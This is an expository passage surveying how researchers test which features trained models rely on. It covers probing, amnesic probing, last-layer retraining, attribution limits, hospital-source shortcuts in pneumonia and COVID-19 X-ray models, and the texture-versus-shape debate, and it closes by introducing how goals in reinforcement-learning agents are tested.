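In one task, the public model needed only 10 conflict examples out of 10,000 to switch to the grammatical rule. Pretraining therefore changed which features the models relied on long after they had become able to use them. The last row is less certain than the others because it comes from a single model, and the pretraining seed can affect the result. That model's pretraining text also came from more sources. Warstadt and colleagues also considered smaller networks for the smaller amounts of text, so network size may explain some of the trend.

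The preference also depended on the surface feature. Most models relied on grammar over sentence length without any conflict examples, but relied much more on capitalisation than on grammar. *Think Twice* (2023) found a similarly uneven pattern in models that answer questions about a text. Models that were larger or had more pretraining data generally relied less on shortcuts, but there were exceptions.

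### Ambiguous examples in the prompt

Large language models can also learn a task from a few labelled examples in the prompt, without changing their weights. Suppose a prompt contains favourable film reviews labelled 1 and unfavourable restaurant reviews labelled 0, followed by an unfavourable film review. The examples fit a rule about sentiment and a rule about topic equally well, so the model's answer shows which rule its earlier training led it to favour.

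*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) describes tests of this kind on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. GPT-3 showed clear biases, such as relying on sentiment rather than topic. Instructions that named the intended feature could shift its answers, especially in versions trained to follow instructions, but strong biases were hard to overcome.

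Training on many tasks does not guarantee less reliance on shortcuts either. *Think Twice* compared two models trained this way, Flan-T5 and T0, on answering questions from a prompt. Flan-T5 on average relied on shortcuts almost as little as people did, while T0 relied on them even more than models fine-tuned on a question-answering dataset known to contain shortcuts.

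## How can reliance be tested when the labels do not settle it?

When two features fit the labels equally well, we have to test the trained model to find out which one it uses. The most direct tests change its inputs, either by putting the two features in conflict or by scrambling or removing one of them.

### Changing the input

These tests can give very different impressions of the same model. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. On test pictures with all four combinations of bird and background, its accuracy was only 38.4 per cent for the combination it handled worst, so the background often overrode the bird. When the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey, its accuracy was at least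 94 per cent for both kinds of bird. Someone who tested it only on grey would have learned that it could recognise the birds, but would have missed its reliance on the background.

Removing a feature also means choosing what to put in its place. The same researchers trained networks on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half, then tested them with the top half blacked out. They point out that black is not neutral, because a network that looks only at the digit may treat an empty space as a 1, which has fewer white pixels than a 0.

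An edited input may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output may change for that reason alone. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *AttributionLab* with a network whose weights they set by hand, so they knew which pixels it used. The network counts the pixels of certain colours and outputs the most common colour. They built a second version that works the same way on ordinary pictures but reacts erratically to unfamiliar colours. They ranked attribution methods with a common test, which inserts pixels into a picture in order of their attribution scores and records how the output changes. This ranking had a correlation of 0.42 with the true ranking for the first network but only 0.02 for the second, which made the test practically useless there.

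Controls can show how much of a change comes from the editing itself. Jin and colleagues, who use a generative model to remove features from medical images, also use it to reconstruct the images without removing anything, and to remove arbitrary features for comparison. For a classifier that distinguishes six types of cell nucleus, they report an accuracy of 0.61 on the original images, 0.58 on the reconstructed ones and 0.52 after removing an arbitrary feature. Removing the shape of the nucleus (its aspect ratio) also gave 0.52, and so gave no sign that the classifier relies on shape. Removing the size of the nucleus lowered accuracy further, to 0.45.

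Some features are very hard to edit separately. Making a symmetrical skin lesion asymmetrical, for example, requires changing its outline, and probably its area and average colour too. *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, by Reimers, Runge and Denzler, proposes a test that needs no edits. A feature and a model's output may be correlated only because both are correlated with the label, so the test checks whether the feature and output still vary together among examples with the same label.

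They demonstrated this on noisy pictures of a box or a cross. Seven small patterns of pixels occur in every box and in no cross, but the network had room to detect only one. Each pattern's strength explained more than 97 per cent of the variation in the output, so ordinary correlation could not identify the one the network used. Within each class, only the pattern the network had learned still correlated with the output to a statistically significant degree. In a test on real skin lesions, the method indicated that a classifier used symmetry to identify seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, but not to identify melanoma.

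This test can still mislead if features are correlated within a class. Suppose larger cows tend to stand on greener grass. A model that uses the cow's size will appear to use the colour of the grass, and only editing the photographs or choosing them better could separate the two.

### Reading and removing features in the activations

A probe avoids unnatural inputs because it reads a feature from the activations that ordinary inputs produce. But a network may encode a feature that it does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks on sentence pairs from MNLI. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the labels, and others on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They then used a probe to predict the tense of new sentences from the activations.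 For one network design, the probe was right 82.8 per cent of the time for the past-tense networks and 82.9 per cent for the others. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. With random vectors instead, the two accuracies fell to 63.1 and 63.8 per cent, but the probe still did about equally well whether or not tense could have helped. In a further experiment with artificial strings of letters, a probe could detect a letter scattered at random. The paper suggests that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one, because if a good enough probe can't find a feature in a layer, the layers above it are unlikely to be using that feature.

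We can test whether a model uses a feature by deleting it from the activations and seeing how the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe to read a grammatical property, deleted the direction it relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until the probes did no better than always guessing the most common value. Then they passed the remaining activations to BERT's last layer, which predicts words. BERT's accuracy was 94 per cent before any deletion. For comparison, they also deleted the same number of random directions.

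| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe could detect where phrases start, but deleting this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Deleting information about the 12 parts of speech did far more damage than deleting random directions, so BERT's last layer probably uses it. The evidence that BERT uses grammatical role is weak, because deleting that information removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing almost any 738 would ruin its predictions.

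Deleting one property may also delete others that correlate with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct values of the property back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy at predicting words recovered to 92.7 per cent for the 45 parts of speech but to only 73.8 per cent for grammatical role, so deleting grammatical role had also removed other useful information.

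The result also depends on the task. In the tests above, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's original training, accuracy was 57.7 per cent. Removing information about where phrases end lowered this by 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4, so phrase boundaries may matter a little after all. The method removes only information that a linear probe can find, and it cannot detect whether earlier layers used that information.

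More recent work on language models deletes smaller parts of the activations. In the Gemma-2-9B study described earlier, Tiwari and colleagues deleted only selected components, which does less unintended damage than deleting hundreds of directions.

Whether an unused feature stays decodable depends partly on how easy it is to extract. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that a probe could decode colour perfectly from an upper layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image network. Training the network to classify one feature made that feature easier to decode and the others harder, though the others usually stayed above chance. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour was much easier to decode after training, and shape was sometimes harder to decode than in the untrained network. Between shape and texture, the network favoured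 shape. It favoured the features that a probe could decode best before training, so probing an untrained network is an easy way to guess which feature it will favour.

Hermann and Lampinen also trained small networks on an easy linear feature and a hard one, an exclusive-or type of rule that matched the label 90 per cent of the time. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80 per cent of the time. A probe could decode the easy feature even when it did not predict the label at all, but could reliably decode the hard one only when the network was using it. So decoding a feature that takes several steps to compute is better evidence that the network uses it than decoding one that is easy to extract from the raw input.

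### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a typical classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations below it,

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d,

where the z's are activations and the w's are weights. If a model follows a shortcut, the lower layers may have failed to represent the intended feature, or they may represent it while the last layer gives it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues separate these possibilities by freezing all the lower layers and training a new last layer on a small set in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The table shows the effect on accuracy. The shortcut in MNLI is the presence of words such as "never", which are more common in contradictions.

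| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The lower layers did not change, so they must already have contained the information needed for the improvement. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) asked whether training designed to avoid shortcuts produces better lower layers. They compared ordinary training with the method of Sagawa and colleagues, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8 per cent with ordinary training and 90.6 per cent with Sagawa's method. After they retrained the last layer, the figures were 91.1 and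 90.0 per cent. None of the special training methods they tried kept an advantage of more than one or two points on any of their six datasets, so most of the original gain came from weighting the features better.

The image networks in these comparisons were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have held information about birds before they saw Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues found that pretraining strongly affects the result. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks without pretraining, on pictures with a digit on top and a second image below. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks used it alone and got every picture in the worst conflict group wrong. A new last layer could still identify the lower image with high accuracy when it was another digit or a piece of clothing. It was much less accurate when the lower image was a car or a truck, which is harder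 to recognise. But when the digit did not match the label in 1 per cent of the training pictures, the network learned to represent the vehicles well.

A retrained last layer may still rely on the shortcut. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested last-layer retraining on photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them. On lesions without a patch, retraining raised accuracy from 64.4 to 85.8 per cent for malignant lesions but lowered it from 94.3 to 77.7 per cent for benign ones.

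After retraining, the network still did better on pictures with a patch, by 13 points for malignant lesions and 18 for benign ones. The photographs may differ in other ways, but this pattern suggests that the patch still affects the answer. Le and colleagues had to make the malignant pictures with patches by pasting the patches on, so the network may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones. They also found individual activations that responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. A new last layer can't separate two features that share an activation unless other activations compensate. The evidence for these mixed activations comes from heat maps, which Le and colleagues acknowledge may be inaccurate.

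### Attribution methods

Attribution methods are attractive for finding shortcuts because they need neither a second training set nor a list of features to test. But to judge whether their scores are right, we have to know which features the model uses. Many benchmarks treat the feature that determined the labels as the correct answer. This assumes that the model relies on that feature, which is what the attribution was supposed to check.

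Faber and colleagues criticised this practice in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021), which concerns networks that classify graphs (sets of points joined by links). According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), one of the problems they describe is that a network may give one of its answers by default, without using the pattern that label is based on. The benchmark then penalises an attribution method for correctly ignoring the pattern. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) gives a related example in which the official explanation is a "house", made of a square and a triangle, although either part alone predicts the label almost as well.

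Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a network on just two pictures. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge, and the other had a circle in the centre and another circle at the lower right edge. The trained network classified both pictures correctly. It still got both right when they contained only the objects at the edge, but when they contained only the central objects it got one right, so it had given both pictures the same answer. The network had ignored the central objects, although the designers had counted them as part of the correct explanation. With only two pictures, the experiment can't show how often this happens in practice.

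One solution is to change the dataset so that a model can succeed only by using a known feature, as Zhou and colleagues did. Another is to set the network's weights by hand, as Zhang and colleagues did in the colour-counting network. They found that a version of SHAP located the relevant pixels but often confused those that raised the output with those that lowered it. *Integrated gradients*, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a blank picture to the real one, passed their test only when the blank picture had exactly the right background colour, a very dark grey. Using black instead made the method fail.

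People may fail to reject a bad model even when an attribution accurately shows what it relies on. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on birds against the sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. It classified 97 per cent of empty backgrounds as the matching animal, so it had clearly learned to rely on the background. Most of the attribution methods they tried highlighted the background. They then asked 54 people whether they would recommend models for sale, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With integrated gradients, the median rating was 3 for a normal model and for one that relied on the background. With two other methods, it was 4 for the normal model and 2 for the faulty one, though some people still recommended the faulty one.

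Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects is harder. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used sets of pictures that included X-rays of hands and knees, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training pictures. They then tested each model's reliance by adding the shortcut to new pictures. They counted a model as faulty if this switched more than 85 per cent of its answers to the class that had the shortcut in training, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10 per cent.

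When the researchers knew what to look for, attributions could reveal the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. Someone who does not know about the tag may only look at pictures without one, and on those the explanations for faulty and normal models were too similar to distinguish reliably. Attributions also sometimes highlighted a shortcut the model did not use. In an experiment with 200 people, no method helped those who had not been told about possible shortcuts. Among those who had been told, only one method helped, and only with visible shortcuts. That method measures how much a model depends on a concept the user supplies, such as stripes. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may also work for unknown shortcuts.

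There is also a mathematical limit. Take a model with one input x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, whose average output is zero and whose output at x = 0.5 is 0.5. SHAP scores must add up to the difference between the output and its average, so x gets a score of 0.5. Three different models fit this description:

| Model | Output for positive x | Output for negative x | Effect of a small increase at x = 0.5 |
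|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | x | rises |
| B | 1 − x | −1 − x | falls |
| C | 0.5 | −0.5 | no change |

The score is the same for all three, so we can't use it to predict what happens if x changes slightly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a general result for methods whose scores add up in this way and are linear, meaning that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. SHAP and integrated gradients are two such methods. If the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, such as neural networks, these scores may be no better than random guessing at inferring how the output responds when a feature changes. The researchers recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs, which brings back the problem of making those inputs realistic.

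### Retraining on altered data

All these tests examine a model that has already been trained. One can test whether a correlation in the data caused the model to rely on a shortcut by weakening or removing the correlation, retraining and comparing the results. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4 per cent when the background matched the bird in every training picture, 73.8 per cent when it matched in 95 per cent of them, and 91.9 per cent when it matched in half.

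Retraining can also show how much of a preference lies outside the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues test image networks on pictures whose shape suggests one object and whose texture suggests another. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet followed the shape in 21.4 per cent of cases. Training the whole network on a version of ImageNet with the original textures removed raised this to 81.4 per cent, but retraining only the last layer on the same altered pictures raised it to just 34.0 per cent. Training the whole network this way also reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.0 to 60.3 per cent.

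Retraining produces a new model, so it gives only indirect evidence about the old one, and both versions need to be trained several times with different seeds. Repeating all of pretraining is usually too expensive for large language models, but researchers can change the fine-tuning data instead, as Warstadt and colleagues did by adding conflict examples.

The altered data can also create a new mismatch between training and testing. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network on birds against plain grey, so it could not learn any link between background and label from these pictures. Its worst-group accuracy was 95.5 per cent on grey test pictures but 75.2 per cent on pictures with real backgrounds, hardly better than the 73.8 per cent of the network trained on backgrounds that usually matched the bird. Either the unfamiliar backgrounds disrupted its predictions, or it had kept associations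 from its earlier training on ImageNet. A low score on a conflict test therefore does not by itself show that a model learned a shortcut from its labelled examples. The stronger evidence here comes from the network trained on evenly mixed backgrounds, whose training pictures had the same kinds of scenery and which scored 91.9 per cent.

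## What have tests of image, medical and language models found?

### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three US hospital systems, using labels taken from radiologists' reports. Pneumonia was far more common in the images from Mount Sinai Hospital (34.2 per cent) than in those from the National Institutes of Health (1.2 per cent) and Indiana University (1.0 per cent), so a network could match many of the labels by recognising where an image came from instead of signs of disease in the lungs.

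A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from both. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. AUC measures how often a model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one. In about 73 per cent of such pairs in the combined test, the sick patient was at Mount Sinai and the healthy one at the NIH. The network could rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital, which is why the combined figure can exceed the other two. A rule that ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861.

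Networks can easily recognise which hospital an image came from. One that Zech and colleagues trained to do this was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from both hospital systems. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side, but most other regions of the image were also enough to identify the hospital.

To test whether this affected the diagnosis, the researchers assembled five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent, and the sets differed only in how the cases were split between the hospitals.

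| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on held-out images from both | AUC on images from Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the two rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on held-out images. As the rates became more unequal, it did better on held-out images and worse in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the correlation caused the network to rely on the hospital. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, so the fall in the last column is less certain than the rise in the third.

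The network trained on all the Mount Sinai and NIH images used signs of the disease. Its AUC on images from Indiana was 0.815, at least as good as the 0.756 and 0.725 of networks trained on Mount Sinai or NIH images alone. It probably also used signs of which hospital each image came from.

Training on X-rays from a single hospital doesn't necessarily remove the problem. A network could tell without error whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai was taken in the emergency department or on an inpatient ward. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 against 32.8 per cent). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency X-rays with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

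### COVID-19 and the source of the X-ray

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups trained networks on positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another, so any systematic difference between the collections matched the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They combined 408 X-rays from a collection of COVID-19 images gathered from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negatives from the NIH.

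DeGrave and colleagues report an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images but 0.76 on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Guessing gives 0.5, so the network lost about half of its advantage over guessing. They also trained networks on the Spanish data, where positives and negatives came from the same region but still from separate collections. The AUC of these networks fell from 0.995 on held-out images to 0.70 on the first dataset.

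Such a fall could have other causes, such as images from publications showing unusually clear signs of disease. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish X-rays, counting them as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. Using simpler networks didn't close it either.

The researchers then swapped the left-or-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's probability of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about one half. For the positive patient it fell only slightly, to about 99 per cent. Hardly any of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. In another negative X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners raised the network's odds of COVID-19 several hundredfold, although the probability stayed below 1 per cent. These edits show that the network relied on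 the markers and on the patient's position, but single images can't show how often either one determined its answer.

A network that scores well at a new hospital may still rely on a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, or the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at hospitals they were not trained on. If one of these features correlates with COVID-19 at both the training hospital and the new one, a network that relies on it will do well at both.

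Removing the known differences between collections may not stop a network from using the source of an X-ray. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), networks still used the source after researchers had cropped the images to the lungs and removed large age differences between the groups. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) reports that image sharpness and contrast differ between positives and negatives in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated. DeGrave and colleagues took the positive X-rays in their Spanish data from one of those three, BIMCV, and the negatives from elsewhere. Careful curation of one collection therefore doesn't help much if the other class comes from a different collection.

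Janizek told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*) that changing the network's architecture had a limited effect, but collecting better data had a large one.

### Texture and shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which analyse a picture through many small overlapping patches, on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The CNNs usually classified these images by texture, while people classified them by shape. For example, a ResNet-50 classified a cat with an elephant's skin as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9 per cent, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers. Researchers had commonly assumed that networks trained on ImageNet relied on shape, because ImageNet's labels name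 objects and people recognise objects largely by shape.

In a 2025 reply, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues point out that the conflict images have texture all over the background as well as on the object, which strengthens the texture cue. The borrowed textures also contain colours and pieces of outline. The human results may also be skewed, because people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) had already found that the amount of texture matters. A ResNet-50's preference for texture fell in proportion as the background of the conflict images was faded towards white.

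Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one feature at a time in ordinary pictures. They cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt the overall shape and a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. The table shows what share of their original accuracy people and several networks kept.

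| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |

Disrupting local shape reduced the basic ResNet-50's performance far more than weakening texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training greatly reduces this reliance.

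### Why the two tests disagree

A conflict test and a suppression test can give different results for the same model. Suppose a network that distinguishes cats from elephants computes

score = 2t + s,

where the texture t and the shape s are each 1 for a cat and −1 for an elephant. When the two conflict, the network always follows texture. If we remove texture by setting t to 0, the network still gets every picture right by shape, and if we remove shape, it gets every picture right by texture. The conflict test finds a complete preference for texture, while the suppression test finds no loss of accuracy from removing it. The network does rely on texture, since replacing a cat's texture with an elephant's changes the answer, but it has another feature to fall back on.

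The studies also differ in how they separate shape from texture. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the networks in the conflict test may have relied on local shapes within the textures. If so, part of the dispute is about whether a small piece of outline counts as shape or texture.

Another difficulty is that shuffling a picture and smoothing it may remove different amounts of useful information. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to correct for this. They describe each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and compute how well these separate the categories, as the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an edit is then

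damage = 1 − (separation after the edit ÷ separation before it).

In a comparison of edits that did equal damage, all five CNNs tested lost more accuracy when texture was weakened than when shape was distorted, which supports the original claim of a texture bias.

However, Jiang and colleagues also used different edits. They weakened texture with an ordinary blur, which softens edges too, and distorted shape by warping the picture instead of shuffling it. Even at their pilot study's settings, which did not yet match the damage from the two edits, four of the five CNNs did worse with the blur than with the warping. The new edits may therefore explain much of the reversal, and blurring probably hurts performance partly because it removes some shape information.

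In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) question the conflict images themselves. When CNNs could choose from all their usual labels, they named the shape in 4 per cent of the images and the texture in 21 per cent, so most answers matched neither. The usual score doesn't show this because it counts only the answers that match one of the two. A model that names 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that names 80 and 20 per cent. People often disagreed about which texture an image showed.

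Kim and colleagues built 6,000 pictures that each isolate a recognisable shape or texture. They scored models by how high they ranked the correct label, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on. On a scale from 0 (only shape) to 1 (only texture), a ResNet-50 scored 0.49 on these pictures, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. But the new score measures how well a network recognises each feature by itself, so the 2t + s network would also seem balanced, even though it follows texture in every conflict.

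Neither kind of test supports the original assumption that CNNs recognise objects mainly by their overall shape. Even the basic ResNet-50 kept 83 per cent of its accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle. The features a CNN relies on also depend on its training data. The same architecture relied more on colour when Burgert and colleagues trained it on medical images, and more on texture when they trained it on satellite and aerial images.

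### Pixels that look meaningless

Some features that predict the label have no name. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest part of a picture that a network needs to classify it. They took CIFAR-10 pictures and repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its answer, until only 5 per cent of the pixels, about 50, were left.

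A ResNet-18 classified 94.8 per cent of these reduced test pictures correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent of full pictures, and was slightly more confident on the reduced ones. Four people who saw 100 of the reduced pictures identified only 19 per cent on average, where guessing would get 10 per cent. The researchers call it *overinterpretation* when a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people.

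The pixels that suffice for one network usually don't suffice for another. A second ResNet-18, trained on the same data from different starting values, classified only 25.8 per cent of the first network's reduced pictures correctly. But a new network trained on reduced pictures scored 95 per cent on reduced test pictures, and Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels contain real statistical patterns. That score may exaggerate how much the pixels reveal, because the first network's answer determined which pixels stayed, so their positions could indicate the class. Networks trained and tested on randomly chosen pixels, also 5 per cent of each picture, give a fairer measure. They scored about 51 per cent, so even a few scattered pixels reveal much more about the label than people would expect.

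The experiment shows which pixels are enough for an answer, not which ones the network relies on when it sees the whole picture. A network may recognise a ship from 50 pixels and still change its answer if someone replaces the rest. The results for ImageNet are easier to interpret because the pixels that were kept often show recognisable things. The Inception v3 network needed on average only 9 per cent of a picture to be at least 90 per cent confident, and these pixels were often near the border. In one picture of a pizza they were mostly on the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light they were in the sky.

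Averaging the answers of several networks reduced the problem, as did randomly deleting a fifth of the pixels in every picture during training. Both increased the number of pixels needed for a confident answer. For the ResNet-18, the deletions lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by one percentage point but raised it from 75.1 to 80.4 per cent on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted ones.

### Language and vision-language models

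The best-known language test is HANS, described earlier, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019. In MNLI, a sentence built from the words of another usually follows from it, so a model that matches MNLI's labels may not be comparing what the sentences mean. Models trained on MNLI, including BERT, did very poorly on the HANS pairs where such a sentence doesn't follow. The experiment with 100 copies of BERT later showed that the size of this failure depends on the random seed.

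HANS is less useful for judging today's large language models. It has been public for years, so their training text may include its sentences. These models also learn from many kinds of text and tasks, so it is hard to show that word overlap predicted the right answer throughout their training. A poor score would still reveal a weakness, but that weakness would be hard to trace to a particular set of labels.

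Recent tests of models trained on both images and text are more informative. CLIP, from OpenAI, learned to match pictures with their captions. In the suppression test by Burgert and colleagues, a version of CLIP came closest to people. It kept 76 per cent of its accuracy when the researchers disrupted local shape, the same as people, and 95 per cent when they weakened texture. Learning from captions may explain only part of this result, because two networks of about the same size that didn't learn from captions, DeiT and Swin, kept 73 and 71 per cent in the local-shape test.

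Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP trained on about two billion captioned pictures. They left each pretrained network unchanged and trained only a final layer on ImageNet's labels. On the new pictures, all three relied more on shape than texture, while the older conflict images gave a clear result for only one. The same labels had produced CNNs that relied on shape and texture about equally or more on texture, so the difference must come from the networks and their pretraining.

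Captions can also introduce shortcuts. In the 2026 experiments on traces left by cameras, described earlier, captions that correlated with camera settings made models rely on those settings.

### When models used the intended feature

Several of these studies include a model that did what its designers wanted, usually after someone had changed the data so that the shortcut no longer predicted the label. The X-ray network trained with equal pneumonia rates could still have identified the hospital, but this would not have helped with the diagnosis. A ResNet-50 learned to use shape when Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues trained it on ImageNet pictures without their original textures.

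Designers can also remove the shortcut from the input. In the algorithm-selection task described earlier, stretching the function's values misled the model. Tanaka and colleagues also trained a model on only the order of the values, and it explained 66 per cent of the variation with or without stretching. The original model did better than that on ordinary test problems but much worse on stretched ones. This solution requires designers to know which information is irrelevant, and they rarely do for photographs or X-rays.

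Some models used the intended feature even though the shortcut remained in the data. The neural network that ignored the source tags on horse pictures had first trained on a larger and more varied collection. The version of RoBERTa with the most pretraining needed very few conflict examples before it followed grammar. In both cases, earlier training had probably made the intended feature easy to use. But pretraining doesn't always prevent this problem, since the pneumonia and COVID-19 networks both started from ImageNet weights and still relied on shortcuts. Pretraining on photographs of everyday objects may do little to make signs of lung disease easier to recognise than a metal token.

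### How often does the inference hold?

The study closest to a general survey is *Salient ImageNet* by Singla and Feizi (2022). They studied 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and identified the five internal features that contributed most to one network's answers for each class. Crowd workers then judged from example pictures whether each feature was part of the object. They judged 1,000 of the 1,160 features to be part of it and 160, or 14 per cent, to be something else, such as the fingers next to a plaster. Those 160 features were spread across 93 classes, or 40 per cent, while in the other 60 per cent all five features were judged to be part of the object.

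Singla and Feizi chose mainly the classes on which models did best or worst, and they took the features from a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, so these figures are not a general rate for image models. They also tested four standard networks by adding noise to parts of the pictures. Noise on the surroundings lowered accuracy about as much as noise on the object. For the drake, a male duck, noise on the surroundings lowered one network's accuracy by more than 40 percentage points, while noise on the bird lowered it by less than 5.

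Zech and colleagues made five comparisons of pneumonia models' performance at familiar and unfamiliar hospitals, and in three of them performance was significantly lower at the unfamiliar hospitals. The record is worse for COVID-19 models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models, and names shortcuts as a major reason. The training data explain much of this difference, because in many COVID-19 datasets each class came from a different source, while in the pneumonia datasets every hospital contributed both sick and healthy patients.

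Published cases probably overstate how often the inference fails. Researchers tend to run these tests where they already suspect a shortcut, and a model that uses the intended feature makes a less interesting paper. DeGrave and colleagues, for instance, chose COVID-19 datasets because the way the data had been assembled made shortcuts likely. But other models may rely on shortcuts that nobody has thought to test for. Nobody had noticed the tags on the horse pictures or the inverted colours at Mount Sinai before the studies that reported them.

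## Does the reward tell us which goal an agent has learned?

An agent can earn the same reward in training by pursuing different goals. Researchers often define an agent's *goal* as the outcome it keeps bringing about when its surroundings change. An agent can have a goal in this sense without having wishes or plans. Testing for a goal is much like testing for reliance on a feature, except that we change the agent's setting and see which outcome it brings about.

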